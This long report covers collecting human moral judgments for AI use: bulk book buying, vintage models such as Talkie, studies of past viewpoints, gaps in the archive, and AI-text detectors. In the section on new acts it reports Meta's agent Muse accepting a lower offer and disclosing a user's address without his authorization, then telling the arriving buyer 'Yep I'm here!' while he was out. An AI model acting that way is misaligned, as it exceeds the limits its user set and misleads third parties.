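In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a large book database, was offering on its website to buy printed books in bulk for AI companies. ISBNdb argued that books from before 2022 were ideal because they contain no AI text, and it promised never to name its clients, according to The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*. Nine days after the first story, ISBNdb took the offer down. It said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page had been "a test of market interest", 404 Media reported. By then, Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, and others had repeated the story as fact.

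ISBNdb's service may never have existed, but someone was buying books in bulk. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* describes buyers with names like Red Sparrow Project, who ordered dozens or hundreds of books at a time on unrelated subjects and never haggled. Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* reports that one bookseller in New York State went from one or two orders a month on one marketplace to as many as 60 a day. In December, sellers in several countries were still reporting mass orders, often from buyers they couldn't identify, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

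The strongest evidence about a buyer concerns Amazon. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* followed a tracking device hidden in one order to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut off the bindings, scan the pages and destroy the books. Amazon said only that it buys books to improve its products and services. Court records show that Anthropic had earlier bought and scanned millions of books in the same way. A US judge ruled in 2025 that this was fair use, partly because each scan replaced a destroyed print copy. British law requires the copyright owner's permission by default, as an Oxford specialist explains in The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book*.

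It's less clear that these buyers want purity. ISBNdb is the only company known to have advertised it. The buyers strongly prefer books with an ISBN, the identifying number publishers have used since the late 1960s, which lets a company track what it has already scanned. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) describes a list of 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. A buyer avoiding AI text might draw up such a list, but so might one who wanted good writing that isn't free online.

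Little of what data collectors buy is moral data. The titles include *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England* and a collection of essays on Plato's views on education. A South African dealer quoted in Fine Books & Collections' *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* sold histories of apartheid. Such books mostly study other people's moral views. Destroying the books after scanning also destroys evidence, because a printed copy is the best proof of a text's date, and nobody can check a scan if no copy survives. Collectors would do better to use library scans. Harvard's collection of nearly a million old books, released to AI researchers in June 2025, covers 254 languages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* (2025).

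### Talkie

Talkie, the vintage model whose leaks helped show how hard it is to date text, has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They used that cut-off because US copyright had expired on everything published before it, as Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) explains.

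Vintage models are appealing because they can respond to questions that no surviving text addresses. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences with a verdict and a reason. Its completions described the death penalty for murder as "justifiable", on the grounds that the crime is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe. They described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", giving as the reason that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

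These completions are AI-written text in an old style. They aren't human moral data, because no person made the judgments in them. A researcher can use them as hints about what to look for in the sources, but adding them to an archive of human judgments would contaminate it.

Talkie's chat version isn't purely historical either. According to its model card, the developers tuned it on material from encyclopedias and from etiquette and letter-writing manuals, then trained it further using a language model to judge its answers, which may have introduced some present-day preferences. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cut-off. The answers in its tuning data could use only words from a source passage written before the cut-off, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". However, a current model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions.

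### The Time Machine Experiments

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study people living now. Psychologists had found that people tend to think morals have declined, although surveys repeated over several decades show little change. The team wanted to know whether a session with Talkie would weaken that belief.

They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a current model. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good". They then learned which kind of model they had, chatted with it and played a guessing game.

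In the game, participants saw an unfinished sentence, such as one about spanking a child who misbehaves, and guessed the model's verdict and its reason. They had up to three tries at each of four sentences and got a score out of five after each try. The researchers adapted the pool of 12 sentences from old survey questions, choosing topics that people before 1930 would have understood and that still matter. After a final chat, the participants gave their ratings again.

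The main measure is the rating for people today minus the rating for people 100 years ago, so a negative number means the participant sees a decline.

| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| After the session | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Average change | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The changes differ by 0.79 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. The effect is a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.56), which is usually called medium-sized. It came from Talkie users' lower opinion of people a century ago, whose average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating of people today hardly changed.

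The effect was smaller for participants' ratings of how well people lived up to their values (d = 0.39). The Talkie group reported gaining more new insight from the session (d = 0.41), but the two groups barely differed on whether it had made them reconsider their own values (d = 0.12). One participant wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking."

Yakura and colleagues set four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such an experiment:

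1. The researchers must say which texts the model learned from and, where they can, check its views against evidence from the period.
2. The cut-off date must hold for the whole system that participants use, including prompts and safety filters.
3. The researchers must report how they chose the questions and answers, because those choices could create the contrast they then report as a finding.
4. They must say what else differs between the two models, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

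The study meets the third condition fairly well, because the team fixed the game's answers in advance and described how they chose them. They sampled Talkie's answers many times and favoured the position it took most often. Participants therefore saw only one view for each sentence in the game, even if the old texts were divided.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Talkie is smaller than GPT-5.5 and writes differently, and its users knew they were talking to a model of the past. Talkie's developers released another model with the same design, trained on modern web text, which would have been a closer control. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to have measured the combined effect of all the differences.

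The sentences in the game covered subjects such as race, married women's work and physical punishment, where old views are most likely to shock, but the ratings were about kindness and honesty. Someone who reads an ugly remark about interracial marriage may rate the whole period lower. That may be fair, but it doesn't show that the new rating is more accurate, and the surveys that show little moral change don't go back a hundred years. Participants also gave their second ratings minutes after the session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

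### Speaking for a particular person in the past

People in 1880 disagreed with each other about as much as people do now, so a model is wrong to present a single "Victorian view." *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write from a specified point of view. Its 866 questions draw on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records and novels, and each question includes a description of the source.

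One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the start of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both accounts are authentic Indian history from the period, and a model that blended them would not represent either one accurately.

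The researchers scored the models in two ways, first by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to several wrong ones. Talkie's base version did best of the seven models, but on questions that called for a passage from a particular point of view, it was correct only 24.9 percent of the time.

In the second, the models wrote their own answers, which Underwood and colleagues scored on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-5.6 scored highest, at 71.7, and Talkie's chat version scored 32.9. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the writer, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the descriptions help.

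The best models tend to exaggerate whatever now seems strange about the past. They write female characters who are too pious and nineteenth-century dialogue that uses "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them. This is a serious flaw in a source of moral views because it makes people in the past look more different from us than they were.

The passages Talkie wrote for a given year sounded, on average, almost 13 years too late. Its training text covers many decades, with more from the later ones, so its answer about marriage may combine opinions from 1860 and 1925 rather than represent the views of 1930.

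Underwood and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use for such models, in which a researcher could take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to it in different years, countries and kinds of writing. That might show where a rule of manners was already fading. No model they tested is good enough for this yet.

### Who got into print

Even a perfect model of old texts would not be a model of the people alive at the time. For an opinion to reach such a model, its holder had to be able to write and find a publisher, and the text had to survive in a library and be scanned legibly. Each step favoured people with education and money. Harvard's library books, for example, dominate TypewriterLM's training text. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where ordinary people gave evidence, make up 0.07 percent of it, and parliamentary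 debates make up about five times as much.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an educated tenth of the population produces 90 percent of the surviving text, and 70 percent of this group approve of some practice, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. True approval is 25 percent (0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 20), but approval in the surviving text is 65 percent (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20). This 40-point error arises without any AI text and is more than five times the 7.2-point error that AI text caused in the earlier example.

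Training adds a further distortion, because people who wrote more have more influence on the model. A bishop who left forty volumes of sermons influences it far more than a servant who left one letter. A collector can partly correct this by choosing texts deliberately. Underwood and colleagues added female authors, a formerly enslaved man's account of his own life, and books printed in English in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. But they don't treat the result as a representative sample, and no choice of texts can recover what people never wrote down.

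### Three uses, tested on a married woman's money

Old texts can be used as evidence of what people believed, as points on a trend, or as guidance for the present. They work better for some of these uses than for others. Married women's money is a good test case because the law and public opinion on it have both changed so much.

In 1765 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "the husband and wife are one person in law." In practice a wife's wages and movable goods belonged to her husband. Blackstone argued that the restrictions on wives were mostly for their own "protection and benefit". His account is excellent evidence of the rule and of how a leading lawyer defended it, but almost no evidence of how many wives agreed.

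The earliest good source of numbers is a 1936 Gallup poll, which asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". About four in five said no. Yakura and colleagues turned this question into one of their 12 sentences. A historian needs both polls, which show how common a view was, and writers like Blackstone, who give the reasons for it. The poll is an imperfect check on a model whose training text ends in 1930, because by 1936 the Depression had made many people resent any household with two wages.

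Tracking a trend requires sources that measure the same thing each time. When American pollsters asked nearly the same question in 1972, roughly two thirds approved, so opinion had clearly shifted. Texts are harder to compare because the mix of authors also changes. Suppose 80 percent of women and 30 percent of men always thought wives should control their own money. If women's share of published authors rose from 10 to 40 percent, support in print would rise from 35 to 50 percent without anyone changing their mind. A series of vintage models with different cut-off dates would show the same false trend. It's safer to follow one magazine or advice column over the years, provided its readers and writers stayed much the same.

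Old texts are least useful for guidance. Suppose the woman who inherited her father's house is married. In England in 1850, a lawyer would have told her that she couldn't sell it without her husband, unless her father had put it in trust for her. That answer is no use to her now. A sermon from the same year about what children owe to whoever nursed their parents might still help, because its reasons don't depend on who owns a wife's property, but it would only give her arguments to consider.

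Some of those arguments were unpopular when they appeared. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called marriage "the only actual bondage known to our law." A year later Parliament gave wives in England and Wales the right to their own earnings, and in 1882 it gave them control of their other property. A collection that ends in 1869 already contains the view that later prevailed. A researcher who asks a vintage model for its most frequent answer could easily miss that view, so it is worth searching the texts themselves for dissent.

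No one can tell from the texts of 1869 alone which dissenters later generations would agree with. Mill is easy to pick out now because most readers already share his conclusion. A few decades later, campaigners who wanted to sterilize people they considered unfit also saw themselves as ahead of their time, and their books are in the same libraries.

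## Finding the moral questions that the archive does not answer

Even everything people wrote before ChatGPT would leave some of today's moral questions unanswered. Some acts hardly existed then. People had judged other acts many times, but when the facts were different. Philosophers and engineers had discussed a few questions for decades, but families didn't argue about them. On some questions, the archive contains many judgments that fewer people now share.

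These gaps need different remedies. If an act is new, a collector has to gather new judgments of it. If opinion has changed, she may not notice the gap, because her search returns thousands of confident replies. She should also distrust any claim that a question was never addressed before chatbots. Such claims are usually false, and she will learn more by finding out who addressed the question and what they left out.

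### Acts that hardly existed

In September 2026 a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, handle his listing on Facebook Marketplace. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. According to the Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Muse Said He Was Home*, the buyer came with his wife and daughter and messaged from outside, and Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" while Robb was out. Robb had let Muse manage conversations with buyers and had given it his address as the pickup point, but he says he never authorized it to accept a lower offer or decide when to disclose the address.

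More people will soon face such cases. On 29 September OpenAI launched a rival assistant, Dots, as Fried reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (2026). Dots and Muse can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to Parvez in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user's legal protection is unclear, as Bramwell notes in *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026).

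People had already thought about purchases by software. In 2014 two artists in Switzerland gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random goods on an illegal online market. It bought ecstasy, and lawyers and journalists discussed who, if anyone, was guilty. Ten years earlier the philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a "responsibility gap", which arises when a learning machine does something that neither its maker nor its owner could have predicted. But ordinary people had left no accounts of having their own software assistant write to a stranger in their name, or of receiving such a message.

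Recent studies show some of the reasons such accounts would contain. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. After it emailed a professor for them, they rated their trust in it at 3.10 out of 5 on average and their wish to be asked first at 4.65. They regretted that the agent had acted without showing them the message, even when they thought the result was good. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which a user and an AI system carried out a hack, with the two roles swapped for some participants. At a medium level of autonomy, they put more blame on whichever had done the hacking, human or AI. If people judged Robb's case the same way, they would put much of the blame on Muse, which can't compensate anybody.

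Attachment to companion chatbots existed before 2022 but was rare. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, searched Reddit for posts by people describing their own romance with a chatbot, and found 7 from 2017 and 948 from 2024. Five forums, all about companion apps, supplied 93.6 percent of the 3,292 final posts. Most of the posts concern bugs, content filters or the chatbot's behaviour. Few ask whether the relationship is wrong, though one person who did ask had searched Google and found no answer. Chang and colleagues kept only posts by people in these relationships, so a collector would have to search separately for any complaints from spouses or parents.

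The worry is much older. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers should not replace people in work that calls for respect, understanding and love.

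However, he was judging other people's attachment to a much simpler program. He had no reason to ask whether a company wrongs its users when it alters a companion they have talked to for years. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who recognized their companion by its personality, which an update then changed. One of them had been giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

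### Old acts under changed facts

People have long had help with apologies from friends, secretaries and greeting cards. One reason to value a written apology is that it took the writer some effort, and chatbots weaken that reason by making help free and instant. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, if the writer had used AI. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), readers took messages labeled as partly written with AI help as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

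*Blissful (A)Ignorance* argues that ghostwriting, unlike AI writing, can be effectively identified as fake. That seems doubtful for a note between friends, which nobody checks. The bigger change is that such help is now much more common. A 2015 thread about an apology someone else wrote would contain the right objection, that the words aren't the sender's own, but the people posting would have been condemning something unusual.

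Schoolchildren also humiliated classmates with faked or stolen pictures long before 2022. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017, and an app that "undressed" women in photographs appeared in 2019. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-safety organization, about one in eight teenagers knew a victim of deepfake nudes.

Faking a picture of someone is just as cruel now that it is easier, so the old judgment of the act still applies, but the old way of dividing the blame may not. A convincing fake used to take hours and some skill, so whoever made one clearly meant to. Now a 13-year-old can make one in a minute from a school photo, and people have to decide how much blame belongs to the child, to the friends who shared the picture, and to the company that made the app.

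### Questions that specialists had discussed

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the civil rights of robots in 1964. A 2021 review by Harris and Anthis found 294 research or discussion items on whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. These works contain careful arguments but few verdicts on particular people, such as a man who deletes a companion chatbot after it begs him not to. Some of the Reddit users whom Chang and colleagues studied wondered whether their chatbots got lonely, and one asked for the best way to torture a bot. Ordinary people's replies to those posts would be moral data that philosophers rarely supply.

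A wider audience discussed simulating the dead. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) uses the word "deadbots" for chatbots that imitate how a dead person might speak. In 2018 the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed rules, based on how museums treat human remains, for companies selling such services. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle told the story of Joshua Barbeau, who had used GPT-3 to simulate his dead fiancée, and readers argued about it online. A collector can find those arguments with a date filter, but they mostly concern one man's grief and contain little about relatives who disagree over whether a deadbot should exist.

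Forums may also understate the objections. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* cites survey research in which older people were more likely to reject these systems on ethical grounds, and few older people use Reddit.

### Questions on which opinion has moved

Gallup asks Americans every May whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023, and was still 64 percent in 2025. A collection of text that ends in November 2022 contains plenty of properly dated argument on this subject, but would probably overstate today's acceptance by several points. Extending the earlier trend would not have corrected the error, because acceptance had been rising for two decades. How often the collector needs to check for such changes depends on how fast opinion moves.

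### An audit of 200 dilemmas

A collector can measure these gaps instead of guessing at them. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

1. She draws 200 current dilemmas at random from several forums and advice columns, covering every month of the past year.
2. She describes each one in a line that leaves out the technology, such as "someone signs an apology that another wrote". She then searches the archive for similar cases and marks each as close or distant.
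3. She asks 100 people to judge the new dilemma and a different 100 to judge the closest old one, giving their reasons. Nobody sees both, because people who do will try to be consistent.
4. She compares three sets of verdicts: today's on the new dilemma, today's on the old case, and the ones people gave on the old case at the time.
5. She counts two sets of verdicts as different only if the share of people blaming the person who asked differs by more than 20 percentage points. Two readers, working separately, note whether the main reasons differ.

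Searching for the word "AI" would mislead her at the second step. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) collected 2,716 posts and comments about AI from Reddit's dating forum. Those from before 2022 were about fake profiles, biased algorithms and automatic bans, and only later ones discussed chatbots that write people's messages for them. An old thread about someone whose friend wrote their messages would be more relevant, but it wouldn't mention AI.

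*Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law* (Lamond, 2014) separates close analogies, which come from the same legal doctrine, from distant ones, which come from another doctrine and deserve less weight. A researcher can grade what she finds in the archive in a similar way. For the borrowed apology, a ghostwritten love letter would be a close analogy and a forged painting a distant one.

For the third step, the judges can use the five labels from r/AmItheAsshole and add a paragraph of explanation, the format that van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave to language models. The INFO label is especially useful because it shows which facts people think are missing. With 100 judges on each side, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points in about one pair in 200.

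The fourth step distinguishes a shift in moral opinion from the effect of changed facts. If today's judges disagree with the original verdict on the old case, opinion has probably shifted. If they judge the old and new cases differently, the changed facts made the difference. Recruited judges differ from forum users, so she should also have them judge some old dilemmas on which she expects no shift in opinion.

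| Result | Dilemmas | Share of all current dilemmas (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Close case found, same verdict and reasons | 150 | 69–80% |
| Close case found, same verdict, different reasons | 12 | 3–10% |
| Close case found, changed facts alter the verdict | 14 | 4–11% |
| Close case found, opinion has moved | 8 | 2–8% |
| Only specialists discussed it | 6 | 1–6% |
| No close case found | 10 | 3–9% |

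The archive falls short on 50 of the 200 dilemmas, or 25 percent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 19 and 31 percent. Halving the margin would take 800 dilemmas. The ranges in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts. If 40 of the 200 dilemmas involve AI and the archive falls short on 28 of those, the share is 70 percent, give or take 14 points, so a collector who mainly cares about AI should draw more AI dilemmas.

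The margin of error covers only random sampling error. A poor search can also make the archive appear to lack cases that it contains. She found close cases for 184 dilemmas. If her search misses 5 percent of the close cases that exist, it missed about ten, and the archive does have close cases for most of the 16 dilemmas in the last two rows. She can estimate the miss rate by searching for cases she already knows are in the archive.

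Posts also leave out some wrongs altogether. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted users' complaints about AI agents into 23 types, taking larger and larger samples of Reddit posts until no new type appeared. This worked well for finding types of failure, but a follow-up with 73 experienced users showed that Reddit was a poor guide to how often those failures happen. The users also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, and people can't post a dilemma about something they haven't noticed, such as an email their agent sent without their knowledge.

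### The case for reasoning by analogy

A gap in the archive may matter less than this count suggests, because people rarely judge a new case without drawing on earlier ones. Casuistry is the practice of settling hard cases by comparing them with cases whose answer is already clear. The bioethicist John Arras gives an example. Everyone agrees that the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments on prisoners were wrong. In the hard case, a nursing home wants to film patients with Alzheimer's disease, who can't consent, to learn why they refuse food. A casuist compares who the subjects are, what the researchers do to them, and where and when. The cases may differ enough that the filming is acceptable without consent.

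In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras explains why casuists trust cases more than theories. People are surer that those experiments were wrong than of any theory about why, and would sooner give up the theory than the verdict. If that is right, an archive full of clear cases is a better basis for new judgments than a list of principles, even if the archive never mentions the new technology. Medicine offers some evidence for this. Feeding tubes and other life support raised questions that earlier doctors had not faced, and hospital ethicists came to answer them by comparing each new patient with a few famous court cases and asking what was different.

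The same method answers much of the moral question about Robb's keyboard. People settled long ago that if you send an assistant to sell something and the assistant misleads the buyer, you owe the buyer an apology and may then complain about the assistant. By this comparison, Robb owes the buyer something and has a grievance against Meta. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, calls for rules, set before agents act, about what they may do, as a careful employer would set for a new assistant.

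### When several analogies fit

This method needs a way to choose the right comparison. Stevens (2016), in a doctoral thesis on legal precedent, points out that one can always find some similarity or difference between two cases. Arras makes a related objection to casuists who want to do without principles, arguing that they can't decide which line of cases a new case belongs to without already having a view about what is morally relevant.

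Suppose the woman who inherited her father's house makes a deadbot from his emails and asks it whether he would have wanted her brother to have a share. It says no, in a style very like her father's. She tells her brother, who is furious.

- **Talking at a grave.** A user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) defends deadbots on the grounds that mourners have always imagined what the dead would reply. By this comparison, she did nothing wrong.
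- **Rereading his letters.** She was right to look for evidence of what he wanted, and right to tell her brother what she found.
- **Holding a séance.** She presented words her father never wrote as his opinion, which wronged her brother even if she believed them.
- **Handling his remains.** *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) reports the view that a person's digital remains deserve respect much as a body does. Her brother should then have had a say before she used the emails at all.

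Each comparison fits part of the case. The deadbot's answer is better evidence than a medium's because it draws on what her father wrote. But it is worse evidence than a letter, because the letter's words stay the same and the deadbot might say yes tomorrow. None of the four older cases combines those two features. Culture also affects the choice, since *The Making of Digital Ghosts* notes that a deadbot may seem natural where people traditionally commune with their ancestors.

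A careful casuist would compare the case with all four and ask which features matter most. The archive contains the four comparisons and the reasons people gave in each, but it doesn't establish which should count for most here. The collector should therefore show the comparisons to her 100 judges after they have given their verdicts, and ask which is closest to their own reasoning. If 45 choose the letters and 40 the séance, she should record that split with the verdicts.

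## Screening newer text with AI detectors

To fill the gaps in the archive, a collector needs judgments that people have written since chatbots arrived, but the date of a newer text doesn't show that a person wrote it. The collector can run each text through an AI detector, a program that scores it for signs of AI writing and flags it if the score passes a chosen threshold. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. They are less reliable on AI-edited text and short replies, which are both common in moral data.

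A detector can wrongly flag human-written text or miss text that AI wrote or edited. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written or AI-edited texts it flags. The harm from these errors also depends on prevalence, the true share of AI-written or AI-edited texts in the collection.

### Scoring how predictable a text is

The older kind of detector relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Chatbots mostly write words that a model rates as probable, while people choose improbable words more often. The usual measure is log-perplexity. For a text of L tokens it is

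−(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A low value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) show why this measure fails on its own. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, which a detector doesn't have, that combination of topics is hard to predict. The passage was far less predictable than the average human text in their data, so a simple detector would have classified it as human. A chatbot's reply about an unusual family quarrel could be misclassified in the same way, because it has to mention the quarrel's odd details.

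The detector Binoculars corrects for unusual subjects by using two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's next-word predictions are according to the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect largely cancels out. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly classed it as AI text. In the 2024 tests, it caught over 90 percent of chatbot texts at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, without being trained on examples of them.

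As *SPADE* (2026) summarizes it, Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with alternatives that a model might have written. Replacing words in AI text with other plausible ones usually makes the text less probable, which happens less often with human text.

The detector Binoculars works poorly on newer text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that it caught 73 percent of fully AI-written texts in a standard test collection, most of them from models of about 2023, but only 34 percent of texts that people had co-written with current models. On recent web pages, it flagged 8 to 13 percent of the pages that a newer kind of detector flagged.

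### Training a classifier on examples

The newer kind of detector is a language model trained to classify texts as human or AI. The best known is Pangram, a commercial product. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram* that its makers start with texts known to be written by people. They then have a language model write a new text on each subject and edit parts of the originals. Because the human and AI versions share the same subjects, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing itself. The company says that Pangram mislabels 0.0041 percent of human text as AI and misses 0.34 percent of AI text.

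Pangram also has a free version, Open Pangram, which gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as AI-edited. The study found a recognizable style in AI-written text but no single style in AI-edited text. Some words still hint at AI editing, such as "notably", which appears 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human ones, though many edited texts will not contain it.

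General chatbots can now detect AI-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked ten models to judge who had written each document, and their accuracy correlated strongly with their general ability (0.94). On the same documents, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the wholly human texts and 96.7 percent of the wholly AI ones.

### Testing detectors on texts of known origin

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and the free detector RoBERTa on 1,992 passages. The human passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, and four recent models wrote the matching AI passages. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mislabeled human or AI text. It was the only detector that kept false positives to 0.5 percent or less without missing much more AI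 text. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did less well, and RoBERTa was unsuitable for any serious decision.

In a smaller check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without a mistake. With only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. The AI texts in both studies were also nearly unedited model output, whereas people may edit a chatbot's reply before posting it in a forum.

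A collector can test for false positives much more easily by running a detector on text from before ChatGPT, where almost every flag must be a mistake. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of such pages, which left some doubt about whether it was picking up early machine text. Visokay and colleagues largely settled this by running the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so nearly all of Open Pangram's flags were errors.

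LessWrong, a discussion site with many long posts about ethics and AI, uses the detector Pangram to enforce its rules on AI writing. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) tested Pangram on 1,226 passages that members had posted before 2020, choosing ones that seemed likely to be wrongly flagged. Pangram flagged none of them. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.25 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 1,226 independent passages, so the test shows with 95 percent confidence that Pangram's rate for passages like these is below about 0.25 percent. Pangram also flagged none of a further 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, which lowers the limit to about 0.16 percent. Confirming Pangram's own figure of 0.0041 percent would take about 73,000 passages with no flags.

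However, testing a detector on old public text may make it look more accurate than it is. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blogger's test on over two million words, also found no flags on stories from before ChatGPT, but it warns that Pangram may have memorized such text during training. If LessWrong's old posts were among the human-written examples in its training data, Pangram could easily have classified them correctly. Unpublished letters from 2015 would be a fairer test.

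A bigger problem is that old text can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity, because it contains no AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false positives were rare on essays from before ChatGPT, but it couldn't measure misses on later essays because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. The false positive rate on old text may also be wrong for new text. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, and a detector would then flag more of their own work.

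### Edited, short and mixed texts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors on abstracts of academic papers that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 percent of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively. The study counts these flags as a danger to honest writers, because many universities allow light editing. But a collector who excludes AI-edited text would want all of these abstracts flagged. For her, the figures give some idea of the detectors' sensitivity, which is rather low.

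She could catch more edited text by lowering the threshold, but she would also get more false positives. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted its "mixed" label as AI.

Short texts are also harder to screen. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and the stranger's three-sentence reply about the father's house may be shorter than that. Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial Pangram remained mostly accurate on passages of under 50 words, while GPTZero and OriginalityAI did not. Dropping every short reply avoids the problem but excludes people who state their view in two lines, and they may judge differently from people who write at length.

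The result can also depend on how much of a text she submits. After a reader accused him of using AI, the essayist Freddie deBoer reported in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, but rated the whole 5,000-word essay containing it as entirely human. He says no AI was involved. Pangram scores a long text in segments and then combines the scores (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025), so the overall result can hide the result for one part. She should therefore submit a forum thread one reply at a time, because a single reply pasted from a chatbot could otherwise go unnoticed among thirty human ones.

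Detectors also disagree with each other. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero disagreed on only 10 of the human ones but labelled 108 of the AI ones human. Passing two detectors is less reassuring if the same company made both. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 and Open Pangram tend to miss the same texts.

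### Why two studies of the web give 10 and 24 percent

Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues both sampled Common Crawl's archive and used Open Pangram, but they arrived at very different figures.

| | Pew Research Center | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 490,000 English pages from 49 crawls, January 2021 to July 2026 | 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls, January 2019 to August 2026 |
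| Text scored | All the body text, however short | The main text, if it has at least 500 characters |
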